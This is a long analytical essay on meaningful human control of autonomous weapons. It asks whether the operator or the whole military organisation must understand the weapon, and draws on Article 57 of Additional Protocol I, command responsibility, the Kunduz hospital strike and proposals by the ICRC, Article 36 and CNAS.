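# Who must understand an autonomous weapon: the operator or the military organisation

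## What must be understood about an autonomous weapon, and who could understand it

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Land mines are a crude early form. More elaborate ones include guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and munitions that circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack. For more than a decade, governments have discussed how to regulate these weapons, and almost everyone in the debate accepts that humans must keep some control over them. Control requires somebody to understand what the weapon will do where it is used, but people disagree about who that must be. One answer is the operator, who activates, supervises or stops the weapon. Another is the military organisation as a whole, from engineers and testers through planners and commanders to the operator.

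Much of the argument takes place under one treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It prohibits or restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, as Human Rights Watch explains in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) negotiated a text on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026, and in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to work for two more years but did not settle whether the result will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

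### How an autonomous weapon comes to strike

United Nations documents use the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the GGE on LAWS, characterised such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition is based on functions, so it still covers a system whose operator has set the target's parameters beforehand.

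In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that seeks to protect victims of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. This process does not require artificial intelligence. A drone that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, nor is a missile that locks on to a target a person has already chosen. Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a human to approve, are also excluded, although they raise some of the same concerns.

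The mechanism explains why the people using the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit. The crew of an ordinary aircraft can pick a particular building and a particular moment. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon picks a description, an area and a period, and the rest depends on what comes within range of the sensors. If two vehicles fit the profile, the user may not know which one the weapon will attack, or when, or who will be standing beside it. ("User" is a slippery word here. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, apply it to the person or group of persons who plan, decide on or carry out an attack.)

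Much more uncertainty remains about a munition that roams for hours over a populated district than about a fixed gun that fires only at incoming missiles. According to the ICRC, armed forces have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. It adds that, except with mines, an operator has usually watched the weapon and been able to intervene. The ICRC also reports that militaries are widening the range of targets and situations, and are investing in swarms and in AI for targeting.

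### Why control requires understanding

Meaningful human control is the requirement that humans keep enough influence over a weapon and its effects to act lawfully and bear responsibility. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report by the British organisation Article 36. The phrase has never been generally accepted. Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, records that Russia dismissed it as politicising the talks and that Israel preferred "appropriate human involvement". Kakko nevertheless argues that the rival terms all refer to the same human role.

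The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control in name only. Kakko imagines a person in a box with a screen. A system proposes an action, and the person presses yes or no. With no reason to doubt the machine, the person will agree with it. Kakko denies that this is meaningful control, even though a human makes every decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes matters worse, but even a sceptical person in that box would have no grounds for refusing a proposal. They would need to know how the system goes wrong, or something about the target that the system has missed.

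Boulanin and colleagues turn this into a two-part requirement. Users must understand the weapon and the specific environment of use well enough to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects there, and they must exercise their own judgement and intent in using force. The ICRC considers using a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain to be tantamount to "blind firing".

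### The weapon, the situation and one's own responsibility

Understanding the weapon means knowing what triggers it, how often it errs and how it fails. The ICRC includes in this the nature of the sensors, what the target profile contains, the risk of malfunction or tampering, and how the weapon reacts to enemy deception such as false signals. It compares this with what the user of a laser-guided bomb has to know, such as that smoke can interfere with the laser. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon has to know whether darkness, rain or jamming degrades its sensors.

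This understanding is functional and does not extend to the code. Boulanin and colleagues accept that users can operate a system without deep knowledge of its inner workings. But they warn, drawing on civil aviation, that when a complex system fails, people who know only its normal behaviour may be unable to work out what it is doing. This "automation surprise" has contributed to numerous plane crashes. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users increasingly need either technical knowledge or the support of technical experts. Being able to predict a weapon's behaviour is also different from being able to explain it. Holland Michel (2020) argues in *The Black Box, Unlocked* that military AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. If tests show that a weapon errs once in twenty encounters but nobody knows why, nobody can say whether that rate will hold in untested conditions.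 A weapon that keeps learning after activation is even harder to predict, because the tests were done on an earlier version.

Knowledge of the situation covers the terrain, the civilians and objects in the area, and the changes that may occur before a strike. It can quickly go out of date. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry troops, the vehicle is a lawful target only while it is used that way. A house occupied by soldiers stops being a military objective when they leave. In an ICRC example, a weapon is meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have converted, but similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could also trigger it. A person might understand the weapon perfectly and still not know that civilians were fleeing along a road through the area. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ignorance of the system and lack of situational awareness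 as separate failures, and calls for both the operator and the commander to understand the weapon's functions and effects.

People must also understand their own legal and moral responsibility, which they cannot learn from a sensor or test report. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. Among other things, they must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and recognise that this judgement is theirs to make. Moral responsibility, as Boulanin and colleagues describe it, involves answering to others and being able to give reasons for using force. They warn of a "moral buffer", in which users shift responsibility for the consequences onto the machine. People can also shift responsibility onto one another. An operator may assume that the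 commander has weighed the risk to civilians, while the commander assumes that the legal adviser did so when the weapon entered service.

Several people could hold parts of this knowledge. What each would typically know looks roughly like this:

| Person | The weapon | The situation | Their own responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the sensors and target profile work | The kinds of environment the design assumes | Design choices and known weaknesses |
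| Tester | Error rates and failure modes under test conditions | How closely the tests resemble real use | Reporting what the tests did and did not cover |
| Legal adviser | Enough to judge whether forces can use the weapon lawfully | The facts of a planned attack, if consulted | Sound advice on what the law requires |
| Intelligence officer | Often little | What is in the area, and how old the information is | Accuracy and prompt updates |
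| Commander | Limits and likely effects, mainly from briefings | The overall picture, mainly from staff | Authorising the use and setting its limits |
| Operator | Behaviour in use, from training and experience | The live picture, if the equipment supplies one | Activating, supervising and stopping the weapon |

These people may never meet. Years can pass between a tester's work and an operator switching the weapon on. The legal review, in which a state checks, before deploying a new weapon, whether it can be used lawfully, may predate the war in which the weapon is used.

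### A hypothetical case: four weather radars

Suppose that a munition searches an area for enemy military radars and attacks any radar that fits its profile. Testers know that it mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one in 5% of encounters. Intelligence staff know that four such weather radars stand in the search area. Assume that the munition encounters each of them once and that a mistake at one does not change the chance of a mistake at another.

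The chance that the munition passes a single weather radar without attacking is 0.95. The chance that it passes all four is 0.95 multiplied by itself four times, or about 0.815. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is whatever remains:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185, or about 18.5%.

Neither group can work this out alone, because the testers do not know how many weather radars are in the area and the intelligence staff do not know the error rate. The intelligence staff may not even know that weather radars matter, and so have no reason to mention them. But the commander needs the combined figure to decide whether and how to launch. Redrawing the search area to leave out two of the radars would lower the risk to about 10%. Letting the munition circle long enough to encounter all four twice would raise it to about 34%, if the errors were still independent.

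That assumption needs checking too, and checking it takes both kinds of knowledge. Suppose the errors come from the way weather radars operate in heavy rain, so that the munition would mistake all four on one day in twenty and none on other days. The chance of a wrongful attack would average 5% over many days, but an attack would be certain on a day of heavy rain. The testers might know about the effect of rain and the intelligence staff might have the forecast, but the commander would still be using the wrong number unless somebody combined the two pieces of information.

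This is distributed understanding, in which several people each hold part of what a decision requires and none holds all of it. An inquiry after a wrongful attack could find the error rate in one file and the map in another, and conclude that the organisation had possessed the facts. But nobody would have known at launch that the risk was 18.5%, because that would have required someone to connect the two facts, calculate the risk and tell the commander in time. Two unconnected files would not let commanders and other users do what the ICRC says they must, which is to assess in advance the lawfulness of every possible strike across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active.

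Even with the figure, somebody deciding whether to launch still has to consider who works at the weather stations, how losing a station would affect people who rely on its warnings, and how much the enemy radars matter.

### Where the understanding should lie

On the operator-centred view, the person who launches or supervises the weapon must personally understand it and the situation. That person acts last, may have the most recent picture, and may be the only one able to call off the attack. Knowledge held in a distant office does not help at that moment unless it has reached the operator. The view also holds that people who release lethal force have a responsibility to know what they are doing and to be able to explain it afterwards in their own words. In the radar case, the operator would have to know that weather radars can set off the munition and that four of them are in the area,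 and understand how large the resulting risk is.

Defenders of the organisational view reply that no individual could understand everything relevant to a complex weapon, and that armed forces have never worked that way. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* gives the state the task of determining whether the weapons it acquires are legally and ethically acceptable, and allows commanders to rely on that determination. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that military leaders already delegate to subordinate commanders who act with autonomy, and proposes "command" as a better model than "control". Even supervision may be too much for one person. In research on robots cited by Boulanin and colleagues, Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke recommend one human for each vehicle, one for each payload and an additional safety officer, or three people for a vehicle with one payload.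 In the case of the radars, a reliable procedure would satisfy the organisational view if it combined the error rate with the map, gave the commander the 18.5%, and turned the commander's decision into limits on the search area. The operator would need to know those limits and keep to them, but could leave the calculation to others.

Boulanin and colleagues want safeguards across the whole chain of command, and they accept that many people exercise some control at different times. But they deny that human involvement at earlier stages can replace control at the point of use, where users must make judgements about a specific attack. Planners could calculate the risk from the four weather radars and draw the search area accordingly. The people carrying out the attack would still have to know what the calculation assumed, so that they would recognise that the risk figure no longer held if a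 fifth weather radar began transmitting.

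## The law of armed conflict: those who plan or decide upon an attack

The law of armed conflict already has rules on what people must find out before they attack and who must do so. The main ones are in Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions and applies to international armed conflicts. Several of its duties bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase that a 2026 proposal would add to the UN text on autonomous weapons. Others don't specify who must carry them out, so lawyers have had to work out whether they apply to the pilot and the gunner as well as the commander.

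### The duties in Article 57

Quéguiner's *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) analyses the article clause by clause. The first paragraph requires constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all "military operations", which include troop movements and manoeuvres as well as attacks. For this reason Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, rejects the common view that the paragraph is a preamble with no force of its own.

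The second paragraph requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as that given to hospitals. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid incidental harm to civilians, or at least minimise it. They must also refrain from an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A further clause requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Attackers must also warn civilians unless circumstances rule this out, and when several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers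 civilians least.

"Feasible" means practically possible given the military and humanitarian circumstances. A commander who takes every feasible step to verify a target has therefore complied with the duty to verify, even if the attack hits a civilian building by mistake. But a commander in doubt must seek more information before attacking, and Quéguiner regards bombing on mere suspicion as a violation in itself. Armies do not have to own the most advanced reconnaissance equipment, but they must systematically use the best means reasonably available to them.

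A similar standard governs what commanders must know. According to the ICRC, they must decide using information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. They must keep gathering and analysing it up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Facts that nobody could have discovered until afterwards do not count against them, but the standard does cover information that a commander never received and could reasonably have obtained. In the example of the four weather radars, the testers' error rate would be reasonably available if the commander's staff could have obtained the test file before launch, and the fact that nobody had asked for it would be a poor defence.

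### Facts from others, judgement of one's own

Quéguiner accepts that planners and commanders nearly always work from intelligence and reconnaissance that other people supply, and that nobody can expect them to know the target personally. Each party is liable for its own part. An intelligence service is liable for unreliable information, while a commander who receives reliable information is liable for a wrong decision made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

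Weighing harm against advantage is harder to delegate. Boulanin and colleagues point out that neither is easy to quantify and that no fixed ratio connects them. Statistical tools can inform the decision, but many experts hold that they cannot replace it. A staff might tell a commander that destroying a bridge would likely kill five civilians and would stop the enemy's advance for two days, but somebody would still have to decide whether five deaths are excessive for that delay.

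The ICRC's online casebook sorts the duties in a similar way. It lists cancellation, warnings and the choice between targets as general obligations, and sets apart the additional obligations of those who plan or decide. The main duties divide roughly as follows:

| Duty | Whom it binds | What others can supply | What a responsible person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Anyone conducting military operations | Maps and reports of where civilians are | How to move and fight with those civilians in mind |
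| Verifying the target | Those who plan or decide | Intelligence, reconnaissance, lists of protected sites | Whether the evidence is good enough to attack |
| Choosing weapons and tactics | Those who plan or decide | Test data, expected accuracy and blast | Which feasible option best spares civilians |
| Refraining from excessive harm | Those who plan or decide | Estimates of civilian harm and military value | Whether the harm would be excessive |
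| Cancelling or suspending | Planners, commanders and those carrying out the attack | Warnings from other units, headquarters or people at the target | Whether the new facts undermine the order |

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies furthest down the chain of command. Quéguiner thinks it is worth spelling out because those who decide on an attack are often not those who carry it out. Sometimes the duty falls on planners, as it did on 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Planners began to doubt that a convoy under attack was military, since Yugoslav forces seldom travelled in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attacks when they learned that there were civilian vehicles among the military ones. In the same campaign, the duty fell on a pilot who noticed a church beside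 a radar after releasing a guided weapon, and steered the weapon into the woods.

Some lawyers would limit what the law expects of the person who carries out an attack. If a commander orders the destruction of every bridge over a river, the advantage comes from destroying them all, and a tank driver who sees one bridge cannot weigh the whole operation. These lawyers argue that the driver has to trust the planners' assessment, and that only those who gave the orders can be criminally responsible. Quéguiner agrees that the driver cannot judge the overall balance, but denies that this excuses the driver from looking. A driver who sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least hold fire until they have left or until someone confirms the order in light of what the driver has seen.

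The driver therefore does not need to repeat the planners' assessment, but does need to recognise facts that the planners probably did not have. Duties also depend on the power to act. In remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), a speaker at a roundtable in Sanremo said that precautions bind those with both the authority and the practical capability to take them. A soldier who cannot recall a munition can hardly have a duty to recall it, whatever that soldier knows. The speaker added that some states had narrowed certain precautionary duties through declarations or reservations.

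### Command responsibility as a definition of control

Commanders can also be criminally liable under the doctrine of command responsibility if they knew, or should have known, of their subordinates' crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report and punish them. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, stresses that commanders must seek out information that is reasonably available. They cannot excuse themselves by citing assurances from superiors or subordinates that they should have recognised as unreliable. The doctrine covers commanders at every level, from the front line to the commander-in-chief, as well as senior civilian leaders.

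Miller, a US Army lawyer, wants to define meaningful human control through this doctrine, as the control that responsible command requires. Commanders do not control each pull of a trigger by their soldiers. They control the operation, by training their forces, issuing rules of engagement, and limiting where and when those forces may fight. By analogy, Miller would require designers to build an autonomous weapon so that commanders can:

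- understand what it can and cannot do, and convey this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and the space in which it operates;
- investigate effectively why it took an unexpected action.

Under the proposal, engineers and testers may hold most of the technical knowledge, but an identifiable person, the commander, must obtain the part that matters and make sure it reaches the operators. A commander who launched the radar-hunting munition without asking what else could set it off would fail the test even if the laboratory had never volunteered the error rate.

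The doctrine works less well as a basis for punishment. It makes commanders liable for crimes, and a machine cannot commit one. An operator who activates a weapon in the honest belief that no civilians are near may not have committed one either. The commander would then not be liable under the doctrine, however carelessly the commander had prepared the operation. Miller responds to the worry about accountability by pointing out that commanders must also train their forces, and investigate and remedy possible violations. Superiors can hold them to those duties even after the weapon does something nobody foresaw. That seems right, but it makes commanders accountable for running a unit badly rather than guilty of the deaths.

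### When the state is responsible and nobody is guilty

States that joined Additional Protocol I undertook to respect it, and to ensure respect for it, in all circumstances. Article 91 makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts committed by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation if the case demands. A state therefore cannot avoid responsibility by showing that one office held the vital fact and another gave the order. It is responsible for failing to bring the two together before the attack if its forces could feasibly have done so.

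Criminal law requires guilt in a particular person. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person must generally have acted with intent and knowledge. Suppose one officer knows a building is a hospital but doesn't know an attack is coming. A second officer means to destroy the building and believes it is an enemy headquarters. Together they have the intent and knowledge required for the crime of deliberately attacking a hospital, but a court cannot convict the second officer because of what the first one knew. An armed force that divides knowledge among more people makes this outcome more likely, even if nobody divided it for that purpose.

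How far ignorance excuses an attacker is a matter of dispute. Quéguiner cites the view of the lawyer Stefan Oeter that bombing on mere suspicion could itself be a war crime, because lack of information is no excuse in such a case. On that view the second officer could be guilty after all, if the evidence for an enemy headquarters had been thin enough. (Whether an organisation can be morally to blame when none of its members is guilty is a separate question.)

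### The hospital in Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), also known as Doctors Without Borders. The strike matters here because the US military published an unusually detailed record of who knew what. People chose the building, authorised the attack and fired the guns, so the case involves no autonomous weapon. Article 57 did not bind the United States as a treaty obligation because it has not ratified the Protocol, although Miller notes that the United States supports many of the Protocol's provisions as custom or longstanding practice.

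Taliban fighters had taken Kunduz on 28 September, and US special forces were helping Afghan units retake it. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the hospital had been on the US military's no-strike list, a database of protected sites, since October 2014. As the fighting worsened, MSF sent its coordinates to several US and Afghan commands. The investigators concluded that five headquarters, including the one responsible for special operations aircraft, had received the location from MSF or through the chain of command. Each command also had earlier intelligence reports that identified the site.

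The aircrew had far less information. They took off 69 minutes early to answer an urgent request, so they missed their briefing and the usual mission information. On the way, a communications system failed, so they could not exchange certain critical information with headquarters. Then a threat from a surface-to-air weapon made them take defensive measures that reduced the accuracy of their sensors.

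Their intended target was an Afghan government compound that Afghan special forces planned to clear that night. The US commander on the ground could not see it from his position. He had a controller, a soldier who directs air support, pass its coordinates to the aircraft. When the crew entered the coordinates, they saw an open field. They searched nearby, noticed a large compound about 300 metres away and asked whether it was the objective. The controller asked the ground commander, who asked the Afghans, and the crew were told that the compound, which was actually the hospital, was the objective.

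The crew had another chance to find the error. After moving directly overhead, they entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, about 400 metres from the first. When they asked for a description, the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side, which generally matched the hospital. He later confirmed that the target was a T-shaped building. Neither he nor the ground commander had seen the objective, and both relied on what the Afghans told them. One of the crew complained that the controller was "being very vague". The crew still settled on the first compound, although it did not match the coordinates.

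The crew did not receive the hospital's location and never compared the compound's position with the no-strike list. They had observed the building for 68 minutes, but no higher command received its position until seconds before they fired. Headquarters could have recognised the coordinates if it had received them in time. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that nobody in the aircraft or the ground force realised during the attack that the crew was firing on a hospital.

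The first rounds landed at 2:08 a.m. From 2:19 MSF staff phoned and messaged officials to say that their hospital was under attack. According to the summary memo by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, it was at first unclear who was firing. Messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground understood what was happening and stopped the strike at about 2:38. By then the aircraft had fired 211 rounds, and nearly two-thirds of the attack's duration had come after the first warning. Article 57 requires attackers to stop once a mistake "becomes apparent". At Kunduz, people who had the facts recognised the mistake well before anyone with the power to stop the attack.

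The investigation counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reports that the toll later rose to 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

The military blamed the Kunduz hospital strike on human error and failures of process and equipment. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that investigators also found that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed. General Joseph Votel, the head of CENTCOM, said that no gunfire had come from the hospital and that the crew had misidentified a protected site (The Intercept, *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings*, 2016). He also announced that the military had disciplined 16 service members (Garamone, *Centcom Commander*, 2016).

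The military reserved the label "war crimes" for intentional acts, such as deliberately targeting civilians or protected objects, KPBS (2016) reported. It therefore concluded that this strike was not a war crime, as MSF had argued it was. MSF first responded to the published investigation by saying it would need time to judge whether the American account answered its many outstanding questions. The charity had received a two-hour oral briefing the day before but saw the text only on the day of release.

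The account warrants caution because it comes from the force that carried out the strike. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, appointed the investigator and then rejected most of the investigator's general findings as unrelated to the immediate cause. Even so, the classified summary, which the military released with redactions, states that multiple commands failed to apply the rules of engagement, the commander's tactical guidance "and/or the Law of Armed Conflict".

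If a war crime requires that somebody knowingly fired on a hospital, there was no war crime, given the finding that the crew and the ground force were unaware of it. But if Oeter is right about attacks on suspicion, the warning signs matter much more: coordinates that led to a field, a second compound and a description that a crew member found vague. In his instructions, Campbell asked the investigator whether the ground commander and the aircraft commander "were aware or should have been aware" of the hospital, and whether they had a duty to know. This is close to the standard of command responsibility.

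The recommendations that Campbell approved dealt mainly with the organisation. They called for written procedures on using the no-strike list and on which command must enter and analyse information in each intelligence system. They also called on each headquarters to accept the risk that goes with its power to approve operations, instead of leaving that risk to subordinate units.

An autonomous weapon could make such a failure less or more likely. Its software could check every target against a no-strike list, which the crew did not do, and Boulanin and colleagues mention hospitals among the sites that planners might program a weapon to avoid. But the list would protect a hospital only if someone had loaded the current version. The crew at Kunduz also asked questions when the coordinates and the picture disagreed, although they accepted poor answers. A weapon that simply matched a walled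 compound and a T-shaped building to its target profile would refer such a conflict to a human only if its designers had programmed it to do so.

### What users of an autonomous weapon must anticipate

No one chooses the final target of an autonomous weapon, so the legal judgement has to come earlier. The ICRC argues in its December 2025 position paper that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. Boulanin and colleagues agree, because from that moment anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. Under a rival interpretation, the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The ICRC objects that the law requires humans to assess an attack, and after activation there may be no human involved to do so.

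This is why, in the ICRC's view, users must assess every possible strike beforehand. They must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and impact, which the ICRC thinks is possible only under tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings. If users send a weapon after enemy troop carriers when they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it as well, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate and unlawful. It takes the same view if users do not know whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger the weapon. Not knowing what the building was helped to rule out a charge of deliberate attack against the crew at Kunduz, but on the ICRC's reading, someone who uses an autonomous weapon without knowing what it might hit is already breaking the law. Who would answer for that breach is outside the paper's scope.

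Users also cannot leave their precautions to the equipment. In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If another weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to use that weapon instead.

The ICRC wants a new treaty to turn these conclusions into specific rules. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only in places without civilians. Users would have to limit the weapon's area, duration and number of strikes, and be able to supervise it and switch it off. Some of these rules go beyond what states agree the law already requires. A narrower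 ban has made more progress. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses a draft ban on using autonomous weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

All of this depends on who counts as a "user". Article 57 assigns its most demanding duties to those who plan or decide upon an attack, but Boulanin and colleagues also include those who carry it out in their definition of users. They note that other writers call the same people "operators" or "commanders". From an ethical standpoint, they widen the group to anyone involved in deciding to use the weapon or in using it, and from a military standpoint, they place users within a larger chain of command.

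The experts they consulted disagreed about how much those users would have to do. Some held that better technology could steadily reduce the need for human control during an attack. Others held that the law requires human judgement in each attack, however capable the machine becomes. Both groups accepted that users must at least control the weapon's settings, the environment in which it operates and their own interaction with it.

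The definition allows a user to be "a person or group of persons" but does not specify whether each member must understand the weapon and the situation or whether the group may do so jointly. An operator who knows the sensors and an intelligence officer who knows the traffic on a road could together meet the study's standard of reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects, but only if they had shared this knowledge before activation and one of them, or their commander, had then judged what the combined facts meant for the people on that road.

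## Article 36's proposal: understanding held by the weapon's user

Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal and policy controls on weapons, has argued since 2013 that informed people must control each attack. These people might include the person at the console, but Article 36's fullest account of the idea is mainly about whoever plans and decides on the attack.

### A complaint about British policy

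In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, his ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, and thought that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal if the control system properly assessed the legal principles.

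Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), replied that people would set some parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that this alone was clearly not enough. It asked the government to commit itself to *meaningful* human control and listed what that required. The operator, "and others responsible for attack planning", must know about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects will be. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. (The phrase itself was older. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), trace an earlier use to an article on robotic warfare from 2001–02.)

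Article 36 called for meaningful human control over "individual attacks". One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without mentioning individual attacks, so it could equally mean control over a weapon system or over some of its functions.

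The proposal rested on a view of what legal rules are. The ministry had treated weighing civilian harm against military advantage as a problem that was hard for a machine to solve. Article 36 objected that it has no technical solution, because nobody can say exactly where harm becomes excessive. It also argued that the law has force because people who could break it choose not to, and that a weapon programmed to comply makes no such choice, however well it performs. If this is right, better software will never remove the need for human judgement. But it doesn't follow that the human must be close to the attack, because a general at headquarters can also choose to obey the law.

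### What the user has to know

Article 36 gave its fullest account of the idea in April 2016, when it published *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* for a meeting of government experts in Geneva. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, and the political scientist Heather Roff wrote a companion briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Both papers propose the same four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action; and accountability.

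Article 36 calls a technology transparent if "practical users can understand how it works". Roff and Moyes want designers to build for these users and "not for an ideal user in a lab". They also want people to be able to question the system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions. A reliable weapon seldom fails, and when it does, its design prevents a catastrophe.

The user must have information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. The outcome includes anything the commander wants to avoid. Information about the technology must cover the target profile and how the weapon applies force, since a heavy explosive that throws fragments over a wide radius endangers far more bystanders than a projectile that doesn't fragment.

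A weapon's predictability depends on the environment in which it is used. In equally complex environments, a weapon that covers a larger area or runs for longer is less predictable, and Article 36 concludes that its user has less control over it. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. Over a longer period, the situation and the commander's aims may change.

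Somebody must therefore activate the weapon while the information is still valid, and may need to be able to stop it later. Roff and Moyes would let "another system, process, or human" stop it, within anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could do this without anyone having to understand anything at the moment it operated.

Accountability applies to the commander of the attack and to the organisations that make the weapon, maintain it and supply the information. Roff and Moyes expect it to influence behaviour beforehand as well, because people who know they will face consequences have a reason to take care.

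Article 36 admits that its four elements do not settle how much information is enough. Its example is a weapon that attacks each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles. Such an attack may be reasonable if the group is in a limited area that the commander knows. As the vehicles spread out, the commander understands less about what surrounds them, and at some point a legal assessment becomes unreasonable. Article 36 does not set that point, and it denies that existing law sets it.

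### The user is not always the operator

Article 36's 2016 paper describes the people who need this information as "those planning and deciding upon an attack", which closely follows the wording of Article 57. It also often refers to a commander. Roff and Moyes write "user(s)", and accept that different people will maintain the weapon, gather information about the area and start the attack. They ask that those who can act or intervene be identifiable afterwards. Article 36 also accepts that the information may come from a wide network of people and machines, but says that knowledge of the outcome, the technology and the context must at some point "coalesce" so that somebody can make an informed judgement.

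Roff and Moyes also describe layers of control, which run from design, acquisition and training before a war, through attacks during it, to investigation and accountability afterwards. Engineers and trainers therefore contribute to control, since a commander cannot understand a weapon that its designers made unintelligible. But control must also exist at the tactical level, the lowest at which the law requires human judgement, and orders from an operational or strategic commander cannot replace tactical control.

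Roff and Moyes would require someone to judge each attack, even if a senior commander had already approved a week of strikes on enemy radars across a province after weighing the total expected harm against the total expected gain. Article 36 argues that a large operation can look lawful in broad outline and still contain individual actions that break the law. It fears that autonomous weapons will encourage people to judge legality at this broader level, because once a munition can search a province, its users may start to call the entire search a single attack. A state's legal review of the weapon would then offer little protection, because the weapon would have loosened the test that the reviewers apply.

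Article 36 and Roff and Moyes therefore accept dividing the work, but object to leaving the knowledge divided when somebody decides to attack. Their position is weakest in its reliance on the word "attack", because, as Roff and Moyes concede, the law only partly defines an attack's limits in space and time. An armed force that defines attacks broadly enough could claim to meet the requirement by making one judgement a week.

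### A looser version from Washington

A year earlier, two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had started from the weapons that armed forces already use. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, divide the requirement into three parts:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful;
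- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre argue partly against a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which in 2014 asked that a commander or operator have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. They reply that people have fought without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a rock can't be recalled once it is thrown. They prefer Article 36's demand for "adequate" information.

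They are less strict than Article 36 about who must hold that information. They argue that not every operator needs all of it, because operators can rely on others, as a pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the lawyers, staff and commanders who approved it. If one person chooses the target and another releases the weapon, each is responsible for their own part. But operators must not trust others blindly, and a "clearly identifiable person" must make the decision to use lethal force. Operators must also have learned how the weapon behaves in certain environments and what its limits are.

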